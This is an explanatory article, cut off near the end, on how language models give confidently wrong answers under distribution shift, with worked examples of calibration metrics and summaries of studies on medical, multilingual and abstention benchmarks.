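# Silent failure under distribution shift: why language models fail confidently when conditions change

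## What silent failure is and how confidence is measured

A language model fails silently when it gives a wrong answer and nothing in or around the answer warns the person relying on it. The danger is greatest when the model is used in conditions unlike those it was tested in, because the tests that justified trusting it may no longer apply.

In late May 2025, journalists at public broadcasters in Finland and the Netherlands asked four AI assistants "Who is the Pope?" for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). ChatGPT, in the Finnish test, and Copilot and Gemini, in the Dutch one, named Francis, although he had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The same answer would have been right two months earlier. Copilot's reply also gave the date of Francis's death, so an attentive reader could have noticed the contradiction, but the other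 two replies contained no such clue. Across the whole study, the EBU counted only 17 refusals in 3,113 questions.

Most other failures are easier to catch. A crash stops the program and leaves an error for the operator to find. A refusal leaves users without an answer but doesn't give them a false belief. A hedged answer can be as wrong as a confident one, but it gives the reader a reason to check, and software can use the hedge to pass the case to a person. After a silent failure, the wrong answer goes unflagged into a report, a database or a decision.

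To count silent failures, researchers usually treat an answer as confident if it meets a fixed cut-off, often 80%. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the small language model that Apple builds into its devices and opens to outside developers. They counted an answer as confident if the model, when asked, rated its confidence at 80 out of 100 or higher. On 110 questions built on a false premise, such as a question about something that does not exist, the model confidently made up an answer 69.1% of the time. The same model refused 18.4% of 310 harmless requests for a summary, so a high refusal rate is not evidence that silent failures are rare.

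The same failure can be silent for a user and detectable for a developer, because the developer can gather more evidence. Pandey and colleagues studied what a user could learn from a single answer with nothing to compare it to. They gathered 858 right and 2,161 wrong answers, all highly confident, and compared them on 15 features that a user could notice, including length, readability and hedging words. A classifier built on those features told right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. A developer can also ask the model the same question five times and compare the answers.

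### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which people use it. Researchers sort shifts by which probabilities change, such as P(y | x), the probability that y is the right answer given an input x.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not. *SHIFT15M* (2021), which introduces a fashion dataset, defines this formally as a case where P(x) differs between training and use while P(y | x) stays the same. Typos are an example in language. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) tested a model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories with essentially no typing errors. The researchers added one typo to each of a chosen share of the words. The stories kept their meaning, but the model had never seen text that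 looked like this.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines *label shift*, also called prior probability shift, as a change in P(y), how common each class is, while P(x | y), the distribution of texts within each class, stays fixed. If developers train an abuse filter on messages of which half are abusive, and a certain phrase is nine times as common in the abusive half, a message with that phrase is abusive with probability 0.90. If they then use the filter on a forum where only 5% of messages are abusive, and the phrase is still nine times as common in abusive messages, the probability drops to 0.05 × 9 / (0.05 × 9 + 0.95), or about 0.32. A filter that still reports 0.90 is badly overconfident, even though no single message looks unusual.

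In *concept shift*, the right answer to the same input changes. The Pope question is an example, since its wording was identical in March and May. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions the names of soft drinks, which vary so much across the United States that a correct translation depends on where the reader lives. Concept shift is the hardest of these changes to notice from the outside, because a monitor that checks for unusual inputs can't detect it if the inputs look the same as before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that any remedy requires further learning, possibly from newly labelled examples.

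Names for types of distribution shift vary between papers. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses "label shift" for a change in the right answer to the same input, and notes that other authors call this "concept shift". When comparing papers, checking which probability changes is safer than relying on the name.

Real distribution shifts usually combine several kinds of change, some of which may be unobservable. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* gives the example of two translators with different educations, who can have slightly different ideas of what a good translation is. Nothing in the source text shows which of them will judge the result. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) separates the observable part of a shift from the unobservable part and points out that established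 methods adjust only for the observable part. Its own method bounds worst-case performance based on how strong the unobserved factors might be.

### Measuring shift against reference conditions

All these definitions compare use with training, which is hard to do for a model trained on much of the internet. According to *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), the training corpora are so large that nobody can say precisely which data they leave out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists distribution shift among several causes of error and gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which "may be unlikely in the training data". But this question is an old riddle, so it may appear there many times. An outsider can only guess whether it does without access to the corpus and a way to search it for near matches.

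*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that broad training widens the range of inputs a model can handle, but the task rule, prompt style, tools and safety policy can still change. A model may look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data, then fail when the goal or the form of the interaction is different. The book also treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution, so a model that scored well when wrong guesses weren't penalized has not shown how it behaves when a wrong answer scores lower than a blank.

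A practical approach is to define shift relative to the conditions under which people have tested the model, rather than the data it has seen. These reference conditions are the inputs, settings and model version on which someone established trust in the system. A useful record of them lists the source, date and languages of the test questions, the prompt and tools, the model version, and the scoring method. Any departure from that record counts as a shift, and one can measure its effect by running the same tests under the reference conditions and the new ones. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They keep 200 radiology questions, the prompt format and the scoring rules fixed and vary only the supporting material the model receives.

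This definition does not distinguish conditions that are unfamiliar to the model from those that aren't, and it includes shifts that do no harm or even help. In the radiology study, a short explanation written by a clinician who knew the right answer raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1%. But the definition is the right one for deciding whether to keep trusting a system, because that decision depends mainly on whether the old evidence still applies.

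Shift is also different from difficulty, and many studies of overconfidence vary only difficulty. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached. The models also stated the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and US life tables supplied the real probability. Narrowing the margin makes the question harder and changes nothing else. At the narrowest margin, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, but the real figure was 9.6%. As the task became easier, they tended towards underconfidence.

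That result matters here because a shift often lowers accuracy, and models seem to be more overconfident when they are less accurate. But it cannot show that a shift adds to overconfidence beyond the effect of harder questions. The Pope question is very easy, and the assistants got it wrong because the world had changed. To separate the effect of a shift from that of difficulty, a tester can ask the model the same questions under both conditions, or choose new questions that are about as hard as the old ones.

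### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in three main ways. The simplest is to ask the model to state its confidence alongside its answer, for example as "90%" or "fairly sure". This *stated confidence* can be collected through any chat interface. However, it is generated text like the rest of the reply, and it need not match any probability inside the model.

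*Token probability* comes from the model's output layer, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives a probability for the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 give about 0.68. This figure applies only to one particular wording. If there are five natural ways to express the same fact, the probability is spread over all five, and each wording gets a lower probability than the fact as a whole. Developers also need access to the token probabilities, which some interfaces, such as the one to Apple's model, do not provide.

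*Consistency sampling* needs no such access. The tester asks the same question several times with random sampling and measures how much the answers agree. Four matching answers out of five, for example, might count as a confidence of 0.8. Wind and colleagues use a score of this type, scaled so that unanimity gives 1, but warn that it measures stability and is not a calibrated probability of being right. A model that makes the same mistake every time still scores 1. The method also multiplies the computation needed for each answer by the number of samples.

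*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) lists two further approaches. One uses a separate model that learns to predict whether an answer is right. The other uses a probe, a small classifier that makes the same prediction from the original model's internal activations. Different methods can give very different figures for the same answer, so a claim that a model is "90% confident" means little unless we know which method produced the figure.

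### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be judged separately on *calibration*, how closely they match the accuracy of the answers, and *discrimination*, how well they rank right answers above wrong ones.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain calibration with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should be right. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1. No finite test can check every value of p, so testers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

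ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The usual measure of discrimination is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

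Suppose a model answers 100 questions under its reference conditions and another 100 after a shift. Its confidence in each answer is either 0.96 or 0.76, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| | Reference conditions | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at confidence 0.96 | 80, of which 76 right | 60, of which 42 right |
| Answers at confidence 0.76 | 20, of which 14 right | 40, of which 18 right |
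| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Mean confidence | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Wrong answers at confidence 0.80 or more | 4 | 18 |

Accuracy has dropped by 30 points and mean confidence by only 4. An operator who trusted the mean confidence would expect 12 errors in the second hundred and would get 40. By the usual count, 18 of those 40 are silent failures, compared with 4 before the shift. The model did use its lower confidence level more often after the shift, but not nearly enough to match the drop in accuracy.

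The ECE after the shift is 0.6 × |0.70 − 0.96| + 0.4 × |0.45 − 0.76| = 0.28. It equals the plain difference between mean confidence and accuracy because both groups of answers are overconfident. If one group were overconfident and the other underconfident, the two errors would partly cancel in the plain difference but not in the ECE. The ECE can therefore be larger than the plain difference but never smaller. The ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so Michael and colleagues also report the plain difference, which they call overconfidence. The ECE also depends on how the tester chooses the bins. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. With only 100 answers, each bin would hold about seven on average, and much of the measured error may be noise.

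The AUROC comes from counting pairs. Under reference conditions there are 90 right and 10 wrong answers, so 900 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 76 × 6 = 456 of them and the two tie in 388, which gives (456 + 194) ÷ 900 = 0.72. The same count after the shift gives 0.63. In this example both qualities have suffered, but they need not move together. Here are two models that each get 60 of 100 answers right:

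| | Confidence in the 60 right answers | Confidence in the 40 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated. From its confidence, a manager can tell that about 40 answers in 100 will be wrong, but not which ones. Model B is badly overconfident about its errors, and all 40 of them count as silent failures at the usual cut-off of 0.80. But a cut-off of 0.90 would catch all 40 without flagging any right answers. Model B is therefore much better for someone who has to choose which answers to check, provided they have labelled examples from which to find the right cut-off.

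Xia and colleagues show the same thing in a simulation with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. Giving every answer a score of 0.5 produced an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. A score based only on the question's difficulty, not the answer, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which would look excellent in most papers. So even good results on both measures don't establish that a score responds to the model's answer, because it may only be separating hard questions from easy ones.

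In the audit by Pandey and colleagues, Apple's model did badly on both measures. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 on factual questions, with an ECE of 70.1 points and an AUROC of 0.47. The auditors give more weight to the AUROC. When confidence is always near 99, the ECE is roughly 99 minus the accuracy, so it mostly measures how often the model is wrong. The AUROC shows that the small variations in confidence carry no information about which answers are wrong.

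### Early findings on image and text classifiers

Researchers had documented overconfidence and its growth under shift before today's language models existed. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small five-layer image network, with a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy, and modern networks had an ECE between 4% and 10% on most of the image and text datasets in the study. Two years later, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of changes in the data. They distorted images in 16 ways at five strengths each, and ran further tests on news texts and advertising data. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the shift grew, whichever method produced the confidence, and good calibration on unshifted data did not usually carry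 over to shifted data. Their classifiers chose from a fixed list of labels, and the researchers could increase the image distortion step by step. Language models answer in free text, and their users may change the topic, the prompt and the tools all at once.

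## Testing how confidence behaves when conditions change

To test confidence under shift, the tester starts from the record of reference conditions and lists how real use may differ from it in the subject of the questions, their language, the date, the wording of the prompt, the documents supplied, and information that is missing or false. The tester then changes one of these at a time and puts the same questions to the same model version. If the language and the documents changed together and confident errors doubled, the result would not show which change caused the increase. Combined changes are worth testing afterwards because they occur in real use.

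Keeping the questions fixed also allows a paired comparison, usually with McNemar's test. The test ignores every question on which the result stayed the same and calculates how often a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, shuffled the answer options of 100 medical exam questions, which should make no difference. After the shuffle, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered four questions it had previously got wrong, and no question went from right to wrong. Four coin tosses all land on the same side one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of any effect. A four-point drop on 100 questions in a new language would be no stronger evidence. A harmless change such as a shuffle is worth including in any test because it shows how much scores vary by chance.

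Wrong answers also need a label for severity, since one wrong diagnosis may still lead to the right treatment while another may delay surgery. With multiple-choice questions, an expert can label every wrong option before any model has run, so the results can't influence the labels.

The report on the test should then give accuracy, mean confidence and confident errors separately. Confident errors, as a share of all questions, are the product of two quantities:

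confident errors = error rate × share of errors that are confident

A change in conditions can push a model's accuracy and confidence in opposite directions. Accuracy shows only how often the model is wrong, and mean confidence averages over both right and wrong answers.

Testing a change of date needs a slightly different design. The tester collects facts that changed after the model's training data ended, such as office-holders or tax rates, and pairs each with a similar fact that stayed the same. The question about the Pope belongs in this set. Without web search, a model will get almost all the changed facts wrong, so the tester mainly checks whether it is less confident about them than about the unchanged ones, or at least mentions that its information may be old. The tester then runs the same pairs with web search on to see whether searching corrects the errors.

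### Radiology questions under six conditions

Wind and colleagues carried out most of this procedure with RadSaFE-200, their set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form. They ran 34 models with public weights, from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, under six conditions:

- *Closed-book*: the model receives only the question and its options.
- *Clean evidence*: it also receives a short explanation, typically about 32 words long, of why the right answer is right.
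- *Conflict evidence*: the same explanation with one distracting sentence added.
- *Standard retrieval*: text retrieved from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.
- *Agentic retrieval*: a structured report from a separate pipeline that breaks the question down, searches Radiopaedia for evidence on each option and combines the findings.
- *Maximum context*: as much retrieved text as the model can take in.

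The radiologist who wrote the clean evidence knew the right answer, so the researchers treat this condition as an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve.

Confidence in this study is the stability score mentioned earlier. The researchers asked most models each question 20 times and calculated

confidence = 1 − H ÷ log(K + 1), where H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of samples that chose a given option, K is the number of options, and the extra 1 accounts for unusable replies. On a question with four options, a split of 19 to 1 gives 0.88 and a split of 18 to 2 gives 0.798. With the researchers' cut-off of 0.80, a model therefore counts as confident on such a question only if at least 19 of its 20 samples agree.

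The radiologist also labelled all 865 answer options for severity. An option is high-risk if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement, and 289 options met that description. A stricter label, "unsafe", covers options that directly support an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. The study's main measure of silent failure, which it calls dangerous overconfidence, counts wrong answers that carry either label and have a confidence of at least 0.80. These are the averages over the 34 models, in percent of all questions:

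| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Clean evidence | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Conflict evidence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| Maximum context | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |

In the closed-book condition, mean confidence was 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. A 19-to-1 vote would get about the lower score, so on average the models were nearly unanimous even when their mistakes could have harmed a patient. Roughly two thirds of the high-risk errors passed the 0.80 confidence cut-off. Clean evidence removed most of the errors, but mean confidence on the remaining high-risk errors was still 85.4%.

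Adding one distracting sentence to the clean evidence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, but high-risk errors rose by about a third and dangerous overconfidence by almost half. Confidence on high-risk errors also rose, from 85.4% to 88.3%. The absolute numbers are small. Dangerous overconfidence rose by 0.7 points, or between one and two questions out of 200 for the average model. Still, a tester who looked only at accuracy would probably have dismissed the change.

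Agentic retrieval raised accuracy by 4.6 points over the closed-book condition but left dangerous overconfidence unchanged at 8.0%. High-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 10.3%, but the confident share of them rose from about 67% to about 78%, which cancelled out the improvement. Mean confidence on high-risk errors rose to 93.0%. Confidence may have risen because all 20 samples for a given question drew on the same finished report. A report that favoured the wrong option would have pushed all 20 towards the same wrong answer, and a score that measures agreement would have recorded this as confidence. The study did not test that explanation directly. The effect also varied between models, with dangerous overconfidence falling in 14 and rising in 18.

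Maximum context had the opposite effect. Accuracy barely changed, but mean confidence fell from 92.9% to 88.8% and dangerous overconfidence fell from 8.0% to 6.0%. This condition took 50% more computing time and made the models' errors somewhat easier to catch, a benefit that accuracy alone doesn't measure.

The errors also clustered on certain questions. On 15 of the 200 closed-book questions, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error, and on two of those 15, every model was wrong. Voting among three models helped little, because all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of closed-book questions. Testers should therefore keep results for each question, since an average hides the few that almost every model gets wrong.

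Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on the conditions of use than on the choice of model. In their analysis, conditions explained 38% of the variation in dangerous overconfidence, and model family explained 17%. That comparison depends heavily on two conditions in which the evidence was written with the correct answer already known, which no hospital could reproduce. The severity labels are also uncertain, because a second radiologist who had not seen the first one's labels agreed with only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. The differences between conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates, because the same labels apply in every condition. The study included no closed commercial models.

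### Translated questions

Translation is a clean way to test distribution shift because the content of each question stays the same. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two human-translated question sets: MMMLU, a general-knowledge exam in 15 languages, and Belebele, a reading test in 122. Each prompt included eight worked examples in the question's language. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the option it chose.

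On MMMLU, Llama 3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages, where it was mostly underconfident. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in every language tested, including English. The gap in ECE between English and the other languages varied widely between models. It was 18.5 points for Llama 3 and 1.6 points for Qwen3, a model trained on text in 119 languages. Olmo 3 was slightly better calibrated in the other languages than in English.

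The results for discrimination were more consistent. AUROC was lower outside English in all eight families, by between 6 and 16 points. For Llama 3 it fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Poor discrimination is the more serious problem for anyone who has to catch errors, because changing the cut-off doesn't improve the ranking. On Belebele, Llama 3's AUROC was also higher in languages that make up more of the web. A company that has tested its system in English and Spanish has therefore learned little about how it will behave in Yoruba. The models tested were small, and the gap may be much larger or smaller in today's largest models.

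### Removing the right answer

Multiple-choice tests nearly always include the right answer, but a doctor may be choosing among diagnoses that are all wrong. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, took 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models had to choose an option and state their confidence. In the table, a confident error is a wrong answer with a stated confidence above 80%, and all figures are percentages.

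| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, original questions | 80.9 | 90.9 | 90.1 | 98.7 |
| Mean confidence, right answer removed | 69.1 | 86.3 | 87.1 | 99.8 |
| Abstained after removal | 19.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 23.8 |
| Confident errors, original questions | 3.4 | 18.0 | 24.8 | 49.8 |
| Confident errors, right answer removed | 18.6 | 42.8 | 42.4 | 76.0 |

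(The study also covers Llama 3, but its figures contradict each other, with more confident errors than errors.)

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o and chose a wrong option on 80.8% of the questions. But its confidence fell by 12 points, and about three quarters of its wrong answers came with a confidence of 80% or less. GPT-4o was confident in more than two thirds of its wrong answers, so it looks like the safer model only if stated confidence is ignored and abstentions alone are counted. Even so, GPT-5's good calibration on the original questions did not predict its results on the changed ones, where its confident errors increased more than fivefold and its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.60.

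The replacement option was slightly inaccurate, because the questions still contained all their clinical information and lacked only the right answer. A model that knew the answer therefore had some reason to avoid an option about insufficient information. Afrasyab used a better label, "None of the other answers is correct", and told the models in advance that one option might be that the answer was missing. On 100 questions from the US medical licensing exam, Claude Opus 4.8 still chose a wrong option 18% of the time, GPT-5.5 12%, Grok 4.3 11% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 6%. On 200 MedMCQA questions, the rates ranged from 25% to 41%. These rates are much lower than the 62% to 81% in the older models, but the newer models, the clearer label and the advance hint could each explain part of the difference. Afrasyab did not ask for a numerical confidence, so the results don't show how many of these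 errors were silent.

Afrasyab's study also shows that the tests themselves can mislead. Another version of the test removed the patient's history and made "There is not enough information to answer this question" the correct choice. The models wrongly picked a diagnosis or treatment 10% to 20% of the time on the licensing questions. The measured rate was 86% to 92% on MedMCQA, but those questions are so short that most can be answered without the part that was cut, so the models were marked down for answering answerable questions. Before trusting such a result, someone has to read a sample of the altered questions and check that the alteration worked as intended.

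Conversations are even harder to score. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations to test whether the model noticed the gap or answered as if nothing were missing. GPT-5.5 answered overconfidently in 14% of cases when it judged its own replies, and in 30% when models from three other companies judged them. On a sample of 50 replies from all four models, the four AI judges found between 66% and 84% acceptable, while the stricter of two independent doctors found 52% acceptable. The choice of judge changed the apparent rate of silent failure about as much as the choice of model did.

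Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tried warning the models that information might be missing, without removing any. The strongest warning said the information might be insufficient and asked the model to answer cautiously. Mean confidence fell only from 80.9% to 79.8% for GPT-5 and from 90.9% to 89.5% for GPT-4o. The questions were complete and accuracy hardly changed, so there was good reason for confidence to stay the same, though the researchers interpret the small drop as a failure to respond to uncertainty. The warning also reduced confident errors, from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o and from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o mini. Presumably many answers had confidence just above the cut-off, and a slight decrease put them below it.

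### Rewording the prompt

People phrase the same request in many ways, and a confidence score should not depend on the phrasing. Xia and colleagues tested whether it does, using ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models. They kept each question fixed and varied the instruction around it in ten ways, for example "answer the question" or "provide an answer to the question". They measured how much confidence varied across the prompts that produced the same answer.

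Confidence moved very little when the wording changed. Stated confidence typically deviated by 1 to 2 points out of 100 on the SciQ and PopQA question sets, and most other methods stayed within about 7 points. A probe that reads the model's activations at the end of its answer was the least steady. It deviated by 11 points on SciQ, enough to move an answer across an 80% cut-off. These changes in wording were mild, since the question itself stayed the same. The measure also excludes every case where the new wording changed the answer, and those may be the cases that matter most to users.

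The larger problem was that confidence stayed the same when it should have changed. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the confidence scores of answers that disagreed. If a model names different cities in two samples, at most one can be right, so a useful score should usually differ between them. The researchers measured sensitivity as how much further apart the scores were for conflicting answers than for equivalent ones. For stated confidence, sensitivity was 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA, out of a maximum of 1. No method averaged more than 0.25 on either dataset.

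Testers can check confidence scores without an answer key by looking for contradictions. Two incompatible answers to the same question can't both have a 90% chance of being right, so if a model assigns 90% to each, at least one figure is wrong, whatever the correct answer is. Labelled examples are often scarce after a shift, so these contradictions can be the first measurable sign that the confidence scores are no longer reliable.

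### Harder and easier questions

Each of these changes may also make the questions harder, and difficulty alone can produce overconfidence. The best evidence comes from Michael and colleagues, who published their analysis plan before collecting data. Across all question sets, the 11 models they tested stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%. On science questions and school reading tests, which were easier, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

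LifeEval, the set of questions about age at death, shows the same reversal within a single task. The models stated a probability more than three times too high with the narrowest margin, but too low with a margin of 20 years, where they stated 80.5% on average and the real figure was 92.0%.

The models differed widely in how well they adjusted their confidence to difficulty. The researchers defined difficulty as 1 minus the best score any guess could achieve, then fitted a line to overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls in step with the achievable score, and a slope of 1 means that confidence does not change. The five models trained to reason at length before answering averaged 0.17, and the six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and its confidence averaged about 80% for guesses that were right 53% of the time.

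All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also discarded 54 replies in which a model used a phrase such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had not planned how to score them. There were too few to change the averages much, but a test for silent failure should count them because they contained a warning.

A tester can use the relation between difficulty and confidence as a baseline by measuring overconfidence on groups of easy, medium and hard questions under the reference conditions. The tester then compares a shifted set with the unshifted group that has the same accuracy. If overconfidence is similar, the shift probably caused harm by making the questions harder. If overconfidence is clearly greater on the shifted set, difficulty doesn't fully explain it. Difficulty can't explain the effect of agentic retrieval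 in the radiology study, because accuracy went up and the models still became more confident in their errors.

### Knowing the answer and knowing when to abstain

A model that declines to answer when it doesn't know avoids silent failure without giving any confidence figure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark that the testing company released in October 2026, measures this on factual questions from business, health, law, science, the humanities and software engineering. The net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal, on a scale from −100 to 100. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

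hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is calculated only over the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it shows how often the model gave a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got 79 right and 12 wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the other 9. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't get right, which is 12 ÷ (100 − 79), or about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere between about 51% and 63%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%.

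Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate of 4% comes with less knowledge. Its net score is not among the benchmark's top three, the lowest of which is 64, so its accuracy can be at most about 66%. At that accuracy, it would give between one and two wrong answers per 100 questions and leave about 33 without a full answer.

| Out of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, at the upper limit |
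|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 66 |
| Wrong | 12 | 1 to 2 |
| Declined or partly answered | 9 | about 33 |

So Fable answers more questions correctly, and Gemini is far better at declining to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. Training can evidently improve either ability without the other. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, despite its limited knowledge. Refusing to answer keeps the rate low, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%.

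For the same reason, the hallucination rate is a poor guide to how far to trust the answers a model does give. Fable was right on about 87% of the questions it answered outright, which is much more reassuring than its hallucination rate of 57%. The two models' rates also cover different questions. Fable's covers the 21 that were hardest for it, while Gemini's covers at least 34, some of which may be easier to recognise as beyond its knowledge.

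The net score penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering adds p − (1 − p) to its score on average, which is positive whenever p is above 0.5. A model that maximises this score should therefore answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, a rule few hospitals or law firms would accept. The benchmark also doesn't vary the conditions. A tester would have to rerun the questions in another language or with a misleading document to find out whether Gemini still holds back from answering under that change.

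### Whether calibration should be the target

Researchers disagree about how much of this testing should centre on calibration. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, want it to become a primary goal of both evaluation and training. They argue that confident falsehoods, needless refusals and monotonous writing are all forms of miscalibration, and that developers have treated them as separate problems for too long. They point out that OpenAI published calibration curves for GPT-4 and that they found no major release since then with an explicit evaluation of calibration. They ask every benchmark to report the ECE and the Brier score alongside accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

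Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

More capable models will not necessarily stay calibrated when conditions change. GPT-5's results suggest that progress brought good calibration on ordinary medical questions, but this calibration disappeared when the right answer was removed. Hu and colleagues say larger models are no better calibrated than smaller ones, but the work they cite, on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, concerns errors that build up as a model generates text, not confidence in an answer. Xia and colleagues also cite several earlier papers in which larger models were better calibrated.

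Hu and colleagues also address the objection that users prefer direct answers to hedged ones. They reply that a system can use a confidence score without showing it, for instance to decide when to search for evidence or involve a person. This seems right, and such uses are the main practical reason to want good scores.

Xia and colleagues raise a harder problem, which is that a score can be well calibrated without depending on the answer it is meant to assess. In their simulation, a score of 0.5 for every answer had a perfect ECE but a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.00 for a score that always matched the truth. Reporting the Brier score, as Hu and colleagues propose, would therefore reveal the weakness of the constant score. But a score that reflected only the difficulty of the question had a respectable Brier score of 0.17. Real methods can have the same flaw. On PopQA, a probe given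 only the question had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82, but its sensitivity to the answer was 0.00. It can flag a question that the model will probably get wrong, but it can't tell a right answer to that question from a wrong one.

Xia and colleagues accept that the usual calibration measures are enough in controlled settings, with fixed prompts and little variation in the answers. A system under shift is usually no longer in such a setting. The ECE and the Brier score are worth reporting there, but the AUROC and the number of confident errors are better indicators of whether warnings will catch silent failures.

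## Why confidence stays high when accuracy falls

A tester who finds confident errors still needs to identify the cause, because different causes need different remedies. For example, supplying documents helps a model that lacks a fact, but it doesn't correct a confidence score that training has inflated. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none covers every case. Each is a hypothesis to test in a given system.

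### Confidence as distance from a boundary

Consider a classifier that sorts messages into abusive and harmless. It computes a score s, positive for abusive and negative for harmless, and converts the score into a probability:

P(abusive) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

A score of +2 gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.135) = 0.88, so the classifier labels the message abusive with 88% confidence. Suppose abusive users then switch to new slang, and a message with the same meaning scores −2. The classifier's estimated probability of abuse is now 0.12, so it wrongly labels the message harmless with the same 88% confidence.

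Confidence depends on how far the score is from zero, the boundary between the two classes, where confidence is 50%. Nothing in the formula measures how closely the message resembles the training data, so a shift lowers confidence only if it moves the score closer to zero. A shift can also raise confidence. A message unlike anything in the training data might score +4, which gives 98%.

A language model's output layer works in much the same way, with thousands of tokens in place of two classes. Each token's probability depends only on the differences between scores. If the two leading tokens score 7 and 5 and the rest are far behind, the first gets a probability of about 88%. If an unfamiliar input lowered every score by 5, the leading pair would score 2 and 0, and the first token would still get about 88%.

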